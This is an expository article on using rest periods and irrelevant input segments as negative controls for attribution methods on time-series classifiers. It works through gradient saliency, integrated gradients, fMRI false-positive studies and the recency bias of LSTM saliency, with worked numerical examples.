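# Negative controls for attribution: testing explanations of time-series models with rest periods and irrelevant segments

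## What a negative control for an explanation is

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. The scores are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what a large network relied on. One partial check is borrowed from laboratory science. It uses a negative control, which is a case where no effect should appear. For an attribution, the control is a stretch of input that should carry no information about the answer, such as a rest period in a brain scan. If that stretch gets high scores, something has gone wrong, though it is harder to work out what.

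### Attribution on a small example

A time series is a list of measurements from successive moments, and a time-series classifier is a model that assigns a label to the whole list. Suppose a scanner takes five readings from one region of a person's brain, three during either a memory task or a gambling task and two more during rest. The classifier computes a number S from the readings and picks "memory" if S is positive and "gambling" if it is negative. Real recordings have many channels. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) write the input as a grid of N features by T time steps, and the attribution as a second grid of the same shape with one relevance score per cell. In the scanner example, N is 1 and T is 5.

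Five ways of computing the scores come up again and again. Write xᵢ for one input value.

- Gradient saliency is the size of the slope of the output with respect to that value, |∂S/∂xᵢ|. It measures how much S would move if xᵢ changed a tiny bit.
- Gradient times input, which *Robust Explainability* (2021) covers in a tutorial on these methods, multiplies the slope by the value itself: xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.
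- Integrated gradients needs a baseline input x′ that stands for "no signal", such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as the average slope along the straight line from x′ to x, times the distance between them: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.
- Occlusion replaces xᵢ with a baseline value and records how far S falls.
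- Shapley values start from the baseline and switch the inputs to their real values one at a time. The score of xᵢ is the change in S when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. There are usually far too many orders to go through, so software samples some at random.

Now take the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With a baseline of zero the scores come out like this:

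| | Step 1 (task) | Step 2 (task) | Step 3 (task) | Step 4 (rest) | Step 5 (rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Weight | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient saliency | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The other four methods | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 6 |

The other four share a row because each reduces to weight times reading on a linear model. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) prove this for gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. It also holds for Shapley values, because xᵢ adds the same amount to a linear model's output regardless of the order in which inputs are added.

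This classifier uses the rest period, through the weight of 2 on step 5, and every method gives the rest period some importance. How much depends on the method, even for a model this transparent. Rest makes up 40% of the recording. It gets 25% of the gradient saliency (2 out of 8) but 50% of the total absolute attribution under the other methods (6 out of 12), because the last reading happens to be large.

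### Controls in the laboratory and in epidemiology

Laboratory scientists usually run negative controls alongside positive controls, which have a known effect and show whether the experiment can detect one. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from building biofilm, a protective coating. The negative controls are wells that get no compound, where the biofilm should grow freely. The positive controls are wells that get an antibiotic that reliably stops all growth. If the untreated wells have no biofilm, its absence from another well on the plate is not evidence that the compound there works. The paper also describes a trial of brain stimulation in which the negative control failed because some people who received no intervention still showed a significant change in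 response accuracy. Something other than the stimulation affected their accuracy, so changes in the treated groups should be interpreted cautiously.

Epidemiologists mostly work with data that somebody else collected, so they have to find their negative controls within it. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in that field in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their definition as two conditions. A control that stands in for the exposure under study must not cause the outcome, and it must share the exposure's bias structure, meaning that the same hidden factors that could distort the main comparison must also be able to distort the control.

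Hunter and colleagues mention air pollution on the day after a death as one such control for studies of pollution and mortality. Next-day pollution cannot have caused the death, but season and weather affect it much as they affect pollution on the day of the death. If next-day pollution still predicts deaths after the analysis adjusts for same-day pollution, season or weather is probably biasing the main result too.

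The shared-bias condition is easy to neglect. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls in which only 4.3% explained why they thought the biases were shared, and they note that nobody can test the assumption directly. The condition matters just as much for attributions. Suppose someone pads each recording with zeros and uses the padding as the control. Gradient times input always gives a zero reading a score of zero, however the model uses it, and so do integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline. The padding would therefore always pass, which would give no evidence that the scores for real readings are sound. The control's position matters for the same reason. If a method exaggerates the end of every series, a control segment at the start won't reveal it.

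Negative controls can mislead in other ways. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* that two opposite biases can cancel and leave the control looking fine, and that a control can also show an association for reasons unrelated to the bias it was meant to detect. A broken instrument that never registers anything also passes every negative control. Similarly, an attribution method that put its entire score on the first time step would pass with any control segment at the end of the series. Only a positive control, a segment that the model has been shown to use, would reveal the problem.

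### Two precedents from brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain, which it divides into small boxes called voxels. An analysis typically tests whether each voxel's signal differs between task and rest. With tens of thousands of voxels, some will seem to respond just by chance.

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations, in ten-second blocks with twelve seconds of rest between them, and gave it the task of judging what emotion each person felt. At a threshold of p < 0.001 per voxel, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared active, compared with about eight expected by chance, and a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres lay inside the brain cavity.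 Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a very lax threshold of 0.25. Many published studies skipped this kind of correction at the time. The journal version of the salmon study reports that only 193 of 260 fMRI articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had applied one.

The dead salmon could not have been thinking about the photographs, so the fault had to lie in the analysis. But a dead fish also has no heartbeat or breathing, and Bennett and colleagues remark that it hardly moved. This control could therefore miss a fault that only appears with the noise of a living brain.

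In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) took scans of healthy people at rest and analysed them as if a task had taken place. The preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), describes one pretend task in which 30 seconds of "activity" alternated with 30 seconds of "rest", and another in which two-second events were six seconds apart. The researchers drew random groups of subjects, ran three standard software packages and counted how many analyses found any activation, or any difference between two groups. With the usual settings, 5% of analyses should produce such a false positive. Across 3 million analyses, tests of single voxels stayed at or under that rate. Tests of clusters, which check whether a group of neighbouring voxels is larger than chance would produce, went far over it. In the preprint, their rate reached 60%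 when the software used a loose threshold (p = 0.01) to form the clusters. The software assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so chance clusters are larger than this assumption predicts. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, estimate that at least 10% of some 23,000 published fMRI studies had used the loose threshold.

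The psychologist Scott Slotnick objected to treating resting-state scans as null data because people at rest daydream and remember things, so the "false" activations may have been real. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017) that stray thoughts can produce a group result only if they are synchronised with the made-up timetable across people. Four different timetables gave similar error rates. Comparing random halves of one homogeneous group of subjects in real task data gave the same rates. In the 2018 follow-up, every subject had a different timetable, and the error rates did not drop.

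The comparison between methods is stronger evidence than the argument about daydreaming. Alongside the standard software, Eklund and colleagues ran a permutation test, which estimates how large chance clusters get by reshuffling the data. When they compared two groups, the permutation test kept the false positive rate at 5% on the same scans where the standard cluster tests failed, so the fault there lay with the standard tests. When they asked whether a single group had responded to the pretended task, the permutation test sometimes failed too, most severely on scans from Oulu in Finland. Eklund and colleagues traced this to physiological artifacts that were similar across subjects, which meant that the Oulu scans were not entirely null data. Removing the artifacts and using a two-sided test brought the rate back to normal.

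### The test, step by step

The control-segment test applies the same reasoning to a single recording.

1. Choose a stretch of the recording that should say nothing about the label. It should come from the same sensors as the rest and have similar noise, so that whatever distorts the scores elsewhere can distort them here.
2. Check that it is uninformative. Train a fresh model on the segment alone and see whether it can guess the label better than chance.
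3. Train the model of interest on the whole series, control segment included, and confirm that it predicts well on new recordings.
4. Compute attributions for those recordings.
5. Compare the segment's share of the total importance with its share of the length.

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind on brain scans, using the rest periods as "a negative control". Over 70% of one standard network's top-scoring features fell in those periods.

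An irrelevant segment's share of the recording's length is a natural baseline for its share of the importance, because scores scattered at random would match it on average. If the segment fills 40% of the recording and gets 40% of the importance, the explanation has done no better than random scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists a stricter ideal, an axiom called Dummy, under which an input with no effect on the function must score exactly zero. All five methods above satisfy it. But a trained network almost always depends at least slightly on every part of its input, so in practice the segment gets some score, and the tester has to decide how much is too much.

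### Three causes of a failure

A control segment with a high score can mean that the attribution method erred. The five methods all obey Dummy, so they give no importance to an input the model ignores, but they can get the proportions badly wrong. For example, a classifier might compute S = min(x₁, 1) + 0.01·x₅, with x₁ = 2 from the task and x₅ = 3 from the rest period. The task reading contributes 1 and the rest reading 0.03. But S stops growing with x₁ once x₁ reaches 1, so the gradient for x₁ is zero, and both gradient saliency and gradient times input put 100% of the importance on the rest period. Integrated gradients and occlusion correctly give the rest period about 3%.

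A high score on an irrelevant segment can also mean that the model really uses that segment. Networks pick up accidental patterns in their training data, and one of these may occur in the rest period. In that case the attribution is faithful, and the score is no reason to discard the method, because it correctly identified a problem in the model.

Another possibility is that the segment was informative. The blood response in fMRI lags behind the brain activity that causes it, so the first seconds of "rest" can still reflect the task. In that case, the model is right to use the segment, the method is right to attribute importance to it, and the mistake was choosing it as a control. The check in step 2 guards against this, but a weak classifier may perform at chance level because it missed the signal.

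Whether a map of scores makes sense to us is a poor test of whether it is correct, because our sense of what is plausible comes from knowledge of the brain and the task, not of what this particular model does. In the table above, a map of 3, 2, −1, 0, 0 would look plausible to a neuroscientist but would be wrong about the classifier. The correct map, with its 6 in the rest period, looks broken. The problem is worse for time series than for images. Ismail and colleagues note in their 2020 benchmark that people can lay a saliency map over a photograph and judge it by eye, but have no comparable way to judge one for a multivariate recording. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which applies the salmon example to machine learning, points to saliency maps that stay plausible even after someone randomises the network's weights. It also argues that very different explanations can fit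 the same inputs and outputs equally well, in which case a plausible map is one candidate among several.

Changing the input gives better evidence. The test replaces the rest period with one from another person's scan and checks whether the classifier's output changes. In the saturating example, changing the last reading from 3 to −3 lowers S from 1.03 to 0.97 and the classifier still outputs "memory", so the method that assigned all the importance to that reading was wrong. In the table's classifier, the same change lowers S from 10 to −2 and the output becomes "gambling".

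## Rest periods in brain-scan experiments

The 2019 test used scans from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), a public collection of brain recordings from more than 1,000 healthy young adults. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a participant was gambling or doing a working-memory task. In the gambling task, participants won or lost money by guessing the number on a mystery card. In the memory task, they looked at pictures of places, tools, faces and body parts. In its harder version, they said whether each picture matched the one two places earlier.

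The HCP scanner records the whole brain every 0.72 seconds. The researchers reduced each scan to 360 numbers, one per region of the cortex, and removed signals that tracked head motion or drifted slowly. Each recording had 38 time steps (about 27 seconds) from an active block, while the person did the task, followed by 10 time steps (about 7 seconds) from a non-active block, while the person rested. The training data came from 566 people and the test data from another 183. The researchers chose these two tasks because their active blocks have similar lengths and contain the same amount of cue time, so a model can't use duration to tell the tasks apart.

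One of the two networks was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series one step at a time, updates an internal state at each step and classifies from the final state. The gradient for an early reading passes back through every later update and tends to shrink on the way, which Ismail and colleagues call vanishing saliency. Their design, input-cell attention, adds a stage in front of the LSTM. At each step, this stage computes several weighted averages of all the readings so far and passes the mean of those averages to the LSTM in place of the current reading. An early reading can then affect the output through the last step's averages, without passing through dozens of updates.

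The researchers first trained models on the off-task period alone. Accuracy was at chance, which they took as confirmation that the period contains nothing useful for telling the tasks apart. They then trained both networks on the full recordings and computed gradient saliency for each.

### The most salient tenth of the features

Of the features ranked in the LSTM's top 10% by saliency, more than 70% lay in the rest period, which makes up 10 of the 48 time steps (20.8%). If each region at each time step counts as one feature, a recording has 17,280 features, of which 3,600 are rest features. The top 10% then contains 1,728 features, at least 1,210 of them from the rest period. That is about one in three rest features, compared with fewer than one in 25 task features. Ismail and colleagues write that the attention network faithfully detected features in the on-task period, but they show the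 split only in a chart and give no percentage in the text.

They also removed the 10% of features ranked highest and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy should fall more if the network depends on those features.

| Network losing the features | Network whose saliency ranked them | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | LSTM | 2% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | LSTM with input-cell attention | 9.5% |
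| LSTM | LSTM with input-cell attention | 6% |

The 2% and the 9.5% are hard to compare because they come from different networks, and one may just be more fragile than the other. The 2% and the 6% both come from the LSTM, where the features in the attention network's ranking mattered about three times as much as those in the LSTM's own ranking. This is the experiment's best evidence that the LSTM's saliency map poorly reflected what the LSTM relied on. If the LSTM had depended heavily on the rest period, losing a third of its rest features would probably have lowered its performance by more than 2%.

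Activity in neighbouring regions and successive scans is strongly correlated, so the network may have recovered much of the lost information from the remaining two thirds of the rest features. The researchers don't report what values they put in place of the removed features or how much accuracy falls when a random 10% is removed. They also don't report how much the results vary when the same network is retrained, so it is hard to know how seriously to take a gap of four percentage points.

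### How the test came about

NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published reviews that give the reason for the rest periods. The earlier scan experiment used only active blocks. The task was to tell gambling from relational processing, in which participants judge whether two pairs of objects differ in the same respect (shape or texture). The recordings were about 43 time steps long. The LSTM's saliency map showed importance only in the last few steps, while the attention network's map showed it throughout.

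One reviewer liked the synthetic datasets elsewhere in the paper but thought the brain scans added nothing to them. The reviewer said the results amounted to "a simple figure", with no detailed discussion or comparison with other work. In their reply, the researchers promised to add the off-task time, which they then described as time when the subject was listening to instructions, and to check whether their network would ignore it. In the published supplement, the non-active blocks are rest periods that also include task cues and the time between runs.

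The new experiment did not persuade the reviewer, who still asked for a more detailed analysis of the scans after the reply and named the synthetic datasets and the metrics as the paper's main contributions. In a short meta-review, the conference accepted the paper by Ismail and colleagues despite "some perplexity about the experimental setting".

This history makes the 70% figure less surprising. The researchers already had maps that placed the LSTM's importance at the end of the series, and they then added a stretch of rest there, so the LSTM was very likely to fail. The experiment demonstrates well how a known bias affects an explanation, but it is weaker as an independent test of whether the bias exists.

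### Two networks and one explanation method

An LSTM with gradient saliency failed the control, and a different network with gradient saliency did better. Because both saliency maps came from the same attribution method, the comparison doesn't show whether another method would have given a sensible explanation of the original LSTM.

Ismail and colleagues used gradient saliency to represent gradient-based methods in general because Ancona and colleagues had shown that several more complex ones can be rewritten as gradients of a modified function. But a modified gradient can give very different scores, as integrated gradients did for the saturating classifier. Running integrated gradients or occlusion on the same trained LSTM would have shown, without any new training, whether the problem lay with the method or the network.

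Knowing that a different network is easier to explain is little help to someone who wants to explain an LSTM they have already trained. The attention network may solve the classification problem differently, in which case its map would describe its own solution rather than the LSTM's. The 6% result partly addresses this concern, because the attention network's ranking did pick out features that the LSTM depended on, but it is a single result from one pair of networks.

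A second reviewer for NeurIPS asked what would happen with attention but no LSTM, in both the synthetic examples and the real data. That experiment would have shown whether the recurrent part contributed to the better maps. The researchers left comparisons with non-recurrent networks to future work.

### Rest always came last

Every recording ended with the rest period, so the 70% could reflect a bias toward rest or toward the end of the series. The earlier experiment with active blocks suggests a bias toward the end, since the LSTM's importance was also concentrated in the last few steps there, and those steps contained no rest. If the rest period had come first, the LSTM would probably have passed the control despite the same bias in its saliency.

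The attention network has the reverse problem, because early readings have many more chances to enter the calculation than late ones. A third reviewer hinted at this by calling the design "more of accumulative rather than sequential". Suppose the network spreads its attention evenly over all the readings so far. The first reading then has a weight of 1 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 1/3 at step 3 and so on down to 1/48, for a total of about 4.5. The last reading enters only once, with a weight of 1/48.

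If the LSTM behind this stage weighted all 48 averages equally, the ten rest readings together would get only 2.6% of the total weight. If it used only the last average, they would get 20.8%, which is their share of the time steps. So a network that had learned nothing about rest could still give the rest period very little importance, just because it comes last. It is unclear whether this happened in the trained network. In the paper's synthetic tests, the attention network's saliency matched planted signals about equally well at the start and the end, which is evidence against a strong bias against later time steps.

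One could settle this by moving the same ten rest scans before the task or into the middle of it, and retraining the networks each time. If the importance stays at the end of the recording, position is responsible. If it follows the rest scans, the network is probably using something in them. Swapping rest scans between gambling and memory recordings would be a useful addition because it needs no retraining.

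### Seven seconds after the task

The fMRI signal takes several seconds to fall after a task stops because the blood response lags behind brain activity. Ten HCP time steps cover only 7.2 seconds. If the control segment directly followed the task, much of it would still contain the blood response to the gambling or memory task.

Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Modulation Alteration to Positive and Negative Emotions in Depressed Patients*, estimated that the overhang lasts 8 to 12 seconds. Their healthy volunteers looked at emotional pictures for 20 seconds and then at a white cross for 20 seconds. The researchers discarded the first half of each rest period and used the last 10 seconds as their baseline. Under that rule, they would have discarded all of a segment like the one in the 2019 test.

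There is similar evidence from the HCP memory task itself. In *Identification of brain states, transitions, and communities using functional MRI*, Bian, Cui and colleagues (2021) tracked the correlations among 35 brain regions in 100 people. They moved a window along the recording and looked for where a model of the correlations fitted badly, which should happen when the window straddles two brain states. The points of best fit, which mark stable states, came about 10 scans, or 7 seconds, after the midpoints of the memory blocks. This estimate is rough because the window was 30 scans long and a rest block lasts only about 20, so the method could not find the beginning and end of a rest separately. Still, the estimated lag is as long as the control segment.

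Researchers don't all agree on whether these seconds count as task or rest. In *Attend and Decode*, Nguyen, Ng and colleagues (2020) built a classifier called BAnD using an existing selection of HCP scans that included 8 extra seconds after each task, but they removed those seconds. So roughly the same period counted as task data in the earlier selection and may have counted as rest in the 2019 experiment.

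All this makes the chance-level accuracy on the off-task period rather surprising. Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models*, present DeepLight, which identifies from a single HCP scan which of four kinds of picture the person was viewing. It was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and about 80% of the time in the middle and later parts of a block. Telling gambling from a memory task ought to be easier than telling faces from tools, and the off-task classifier had ten scans to work with. DeepLight did have the advantage of using whole-brain images instead of regional averages. But if the ten scans came straight after the task, a good classifier should have performed better than chance.

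One possible explanation is that the 10 steps did not come straight after the task. Thomas and colleagues describe each run of the memory task as eight task blocks and only four rest blocks, so at least half of the task blocks had no rest block directly after them. Ismail and colleagues say that the steps came "from a non-active block" but don't say how they chose the block or where in it the steps began. Scans from late in a rest period would contain little lagged signal from the task. Scans taken during a task cue would raise a different problem, because a cue belongs to a particular task and the person has to read or look at it. In the easier version of the memory task, for instance, the cue is the picture to look out for.

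The classifier may also have failed to learn. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same kind of network, an LSTM, on seven HCP tasks. When they trained it together with the layers that extract features from each scan, it reached only 53.4% accuracy, although they tried many settings. BAnD reached 95.1%, and an LSTM trained on top of BAnD's feature-extracting layers reached 97.0%. The scans therefore contained the information, and the first LSTM's low score reflected its training more than the data. Ismail and colleagues used regional averages and far smaller inputs, so their networks may have been easier to train, but they do not report how well the off-task classifiers perform on data known to be informative.

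The size of the test set also matters. If each of the 183 test subjects contributed one recording per task, a classifier that guessed at random would usually score between about 45% and 55%, so a weak signal that allowed 53% accuracy would look the same as no signal. The researchers report neither the accuracy nor the number of recordings.

A better version of the check would also train the same classifier on ten scans from the middle of the task, as a positive control. If it did well there, chance accuracy on the rest scans would be much stronger evidence. Comparing different parts of the rest period would also help. An HCP rest block lasts 15 seconds, enough for two ten-scan segments, and any lingering task signal should be stronger in the first. Even then, chance accuracy would only show that the segment is useless alone, since rest can still help a network interpret the task period, for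 example as a baseline.

The lag is a good reason to doubt that the rest period was free of task signal, and the reported check only partly removes that doubt. But even if lingering task signal made the rest period useful to the LSTM, the LSTM's saliency map would still be unconvincing, because removing the features it highlighted reduced the LSTM's performance by only 2%, while removing those highlighted for the other network reduced it by 6%.

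### Importance over time in other brain decoders

Because of the lag, importance in a correct map of an HCP recording should be low for the first few seconds of a task, rise as the blood responds, and continue for a while after the task ends. A map that matched the task's official start and end exactly would be suspicious.

DeepLight's explanations show the delay at the start of a block. Thomas and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it. They compared the relevance maps with regions that earlier studies had linked to faces and places. At the beginning of a block, DeepLight gave similar probabilities to all four kinds of picture. Relevance in the expected regions started to peak 5 seconds into the block. A simpler linear classifier showed much less change over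 the block.

DeepLight explains each scan separately, so it doesn't have the end bias of the 2019 LSTM. Its own LSTM reads horizontal slices of one brain image, in both directions, instead of successive moments. The researchers removed all the rest blocks before the analysis, so their results show when relevance appears but not whether it goes away. Their main test of the maps was agreement with known brain regions, which tests only plausibility.

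BAnD does combine scans over time. It turns each scan into a list of features and passes the lists to a transformer, a network that can relate any two time steps directly. Nguyen and colleagues trained a version with a single set of attention weights, which is easier to read, and averaged the weights over correctly classified recordings. The 7th scan had a strong influence in all seven tasks. They suggest that the delay in the blood signal may be the reason. The timing fits, since the 7th scan falls about 5 seconds after the start, when DeepLight's relevance begins to peak.

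Position is another possible reason for the high attention at the 7th scan. BAnD receives each time step's number along with the scan, and every test recording started at the beginning of its task, so the 7th scan always fell at the 5-second mark. The motor task can help separate position from brain activity. Its recordings have only 16 scans, and the researchers repeated short recordings until they were long enough, so in the 32-scan version each motor recording appears twice and its 7th scan recurs as the 23rd. If attention followed brain activity alone, it should be high at both places, but Nguyen and colleagues mention only the 7th. This isn't conclusive, because a network doesn't need to use the second copy. Starting the test recordings a few scans later would be a simple way to find out.

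DeepLight and BAnD had no rest periods in their input, but *Learning Dynamic Graph Representation of Brain Connectome with Spatio-Temporal Attention* (Kim, Ye and Kim, 2021) kept them. Its system, STAGIN, measures which brain regions' activity rises and falls together within a moving window, turns each window into a network of connected regions and uses a transformer to combine the windows. It identified which of seven HCP tasks a person was doing with 99.2% accuracy. The researchers did not give STAGIN the timing of the task and rest periods, but when they averaged its attention weights over everyone who did the memory task, the alternation between task and rest was clearly visible.

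This resembles the result sought in the 2019 experiment, but with several differences besides the use of complete recordings with rest in many places. Each window covers 36 seconds and a rest block lasts 15, so every window that includes a whole rest block also includes at least 21 seconds of something else. The lag blurs the boundary further. Kim and colleagues report that the pattern follows the timing, but not how much of the attention went to rest. Finally, attention weights describe how the transformer mixes its windows, not how much each window affects the answer.

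More fundamentally, rest is a poor negative control for this classifier. The seven tasks have different schedules, so the timing of rest can reveal the task. Kim and colleagues suggest that methods that average over the whole recording do badly because they lose the timing. A network could use the position of the rest blocks to recognise the memory task, so high scores during rest could be correct. In the 2019 experiment, every recording had the same 38 steps of task and 10 of rest, which removed this clue.

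Kim and colleagues trained the network on random slices of 150 scans, partly to prevent it from learning the exact times at which blocks begin. This makes it less likely that the pattern in the attention weights only reflects a memorised schedule. The network could still use the spacing between blocks, which stays the same wherever the slice begins.

### Whether others took up the check

This later work shows little sign of the full test, which means setting aside a rest segment, showing that it is uninformative and measuring its share of the importance. BAnD's developers removed the seconds after each task. STAGIN's developers compared attention with the schedule but did not run the full test. These few studies can't establish how common the test has become.

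The most systematic comparison among them uses different controls. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, tested a range of attribution methods on three brain-scan datasets, two of them from the HCP. In one control, they replaced the trained network's weights with random ones, and in another, they trained a network on shuffled labels. In both cases, a good method should produce a different map from the one it produces for the original network. They trained each network ten times because training results vary by chance. Repeated training would also have been useful in the 2019 experiment.

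They could not have run the rest-period test on this data. Before training, they condensed each trial into a single brain map by fitting a model of the expected blood response, with the rest periods as the baseline. This accounts for the lag in the response but leaves no time axis, so there is no rest period to score. Their results are still relevant to how far to trust a map that looks right. Gradient saliency and related methods agreed best with earlier findings about the brain, but integrated gradients and similar methods were better at identifying the activity that the network's output depended on.

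Some newer models are trained on scans that have no off-task period. *Brain-Semantoks* (Gijsen, Schulz and Ritter, 2025) describes a model pretrained on 39,139 recordings of people at rest. Pretraining rewards the model for producing the same summary from two different stretches of one person's scan, and the researchers then use the summaries to predict age, sex, psychiatric diagnoses and test scores. Resting scans contain information about labels like these, and STAGIN could already use them to tell men from women with 88% accuracy. The 2019 experiment could treat rest as empty only because its labels described what people had been doing a few seconds earlier, so tests of models that predict age or diagnosis would need a different control.

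## Why recurrent networks show importance at the end of a sequence

The LSTM in the 2019 experiment showed importance near the end of the recording whether or not there was a rest period there. This is probably because in LSTMs and other recurrent networks, an early reading can reach the output only through the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network updates at every step.

### The forget gate

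An LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell state c, which serves as its longer-term memory. At step t it computes

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t and h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t),

where c̃_t is new content and h_t is the hidden state. The forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t are numbers between 0 and 1. They set how much of the old cell state stays, how much new content enters and how much of the result reaches the hidden state.

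By the chain rule, the gradient of the output S for an early reading x_t is a product that runs through every later step up to the last one, T:

∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T × (∂h_T/∂h_(T−1) × … × ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t) × ∂h_t/∂x_t.

Only the part in brackets gets longer as x_t gets earlier. Ismail and colleagues expand one of its derivatives, and most of the resulting terms contain a weight matrix. They argue that these terms vanish under repeated multiplication if the matrix's largest eigenvalue (roughly, how much it can stretch a vector each time) is below 1, which leaves o_t · (1 − tanh²(c_t)) · f_t for each step.

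This formula overstates the shrinkage because it applies the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step, while an LSTM passes its cell state to the next step without either. If we follow the cell state directly and drop the same weight-matrix terms, the derivative of c_T with respect to c_t is f_(t+1) × … × f_T. The output gate and tanh enter only once, at the last step. An LSTM can therefore retain early readings as long as its forget gates stay close to 1.

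The effect is easy to calculate for a network with a single memory value and a fixed gate f. Let h_t = f · h_(t−1) + x_t, with 48 steps as in the brain-scan test and the final h as the output. The gradient for x_t is f^(48−t), so the last 10 steps account for (1 − f¹⁰)/(1 − f⁴⁸) of the total. That is 66% when f = 0.9 and 25% when f = 0.99. When f = 1, it is 20.8%, the same as their share of the sequence length.

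The gradient here exactly measures how each reading affects the output. With f = 0.9, raising the last reading by 1 raises the output by 1, while raising the first by 1 raises it by 0.007. If the last ten readings came from a rest period, the network would fail the control, but the saliency map would correctly show the model's bias toward late readings.

The example also affects how to interpret the 2019 off-task result, which counted features in the top tenth by saliency, because ranking exaggerates small differences. At f = 0.99, the last ten steps account for only a quarter of the gradient, but they include all five of the highest-scoring steps, which make up the top tenth.

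A real LSTM learns its gates, starting from initial values. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, repeat the usual advice to start the forget gate's bias, a constant inside the gate, between 1 and 2. With no other input, a bias of 1 gives a gate value of 0.73, at which the last 10 of 48 steps would hold 96% of the gradient. A bias of 2 gives a gate value of 0.88, and the share would be 72%. The gradient is therefore concentrated in the late steps when training begins, and training has to change the gates to reduce that concentration.

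Maini and colleagues measured the gradient in bidirectional LSTMs, which pair one LSTM reading forwards with another reading backwards, so that both ends of the text are close to the output. After training on 500 film reviews, the gradient at the middle of the text was only around 10⁻⁶. It recovered with more training. But with only 1,000 training examples, the network learned to classify nearly all of them from the words at the two ends before its gates had learned to let the gradient through.

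They also ran a test that doesn't use gradients, in which they replaced short runs of words with an "unknown word" token and recorded how much the network's confidence changed. Words near the two ends mattered most. This bias largely disappeared in networks with pooling, which combine the hidden states from all steps instead of using only the final ones. The test is good evidence that the LSTMs' behavior, and not just their gradients, was biased toward the ends.

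### The box experiments

Ismail and colleagues tested saliency on synthetic data in which they knew where the signal was. Each example was a grid of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. They added 1 to every cell inside a box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered steps 0–30, 30–70 or 70–100, and the cells outside it contained no information about the class.

Each map's score is its weighted Jaccard similarity to the input, Σ min(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ), where xᵢ is the input value of cell i and Rᵢ is its saliency. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table gives each network's accuracy followed by this score.

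| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

On the early box, the plain LSTM did little better than chance. It had learned almost nothing from the box, so leaving the box out of its saliency map was probably correct. Training and saliency rely on the same chain of derivatives, and when that chain shrinks to zero, the network can't learn from early steps. We can therefore conclude very little about saliency from this result, which reflects the LSTM's weakness as a classifier.

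Many of the other zeros have the same explanation, since across the six datasets in the main results, the plain LSTM was close to chance on four and the bidirectional LSTM on five. The 2020 benchmark avoids this problem by testing only accurate models. The bidirectional LSTM's 50.7% on the early box is odd, because its backward half processes that part of the sequence last. Perhaps the classifier took both halves' states at the last time step, when the backward half has processed only that step.

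The middle box is a much better test. The LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy, which is impossible on this data without using the box, yet its map scored 0.000. The network with max pooling is an even clearer case. Max pooling passes on the highest value that each hidden unit reached at any step, so early steps have a short route to the output. This network was 99.9% accurate on the early box, but its map still scored 0.002. The model clearly relied on the box, so the low score points to a fault in the explanation or the scoring.

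The scoring formula may well be the cause. It compares saliency with the size of the input values, not with the position of the box, and noise averages about 0.8 per cell in size, compared with 1.2 inside the box. If the early box spans all 100 features, a perfect map, with 1 inside the box and 0 outside, would score about 0.23, while a useless map with 1 in every cell would score about 0.54. The score also depends on the map's scale, so a map with 0.01 in the right cells and 0 elsewhere would score only 0.003. A NeurIPS reviewer questioned the logic of comparing an example with its own saliency map, but was satisfied by the researchers' reply.

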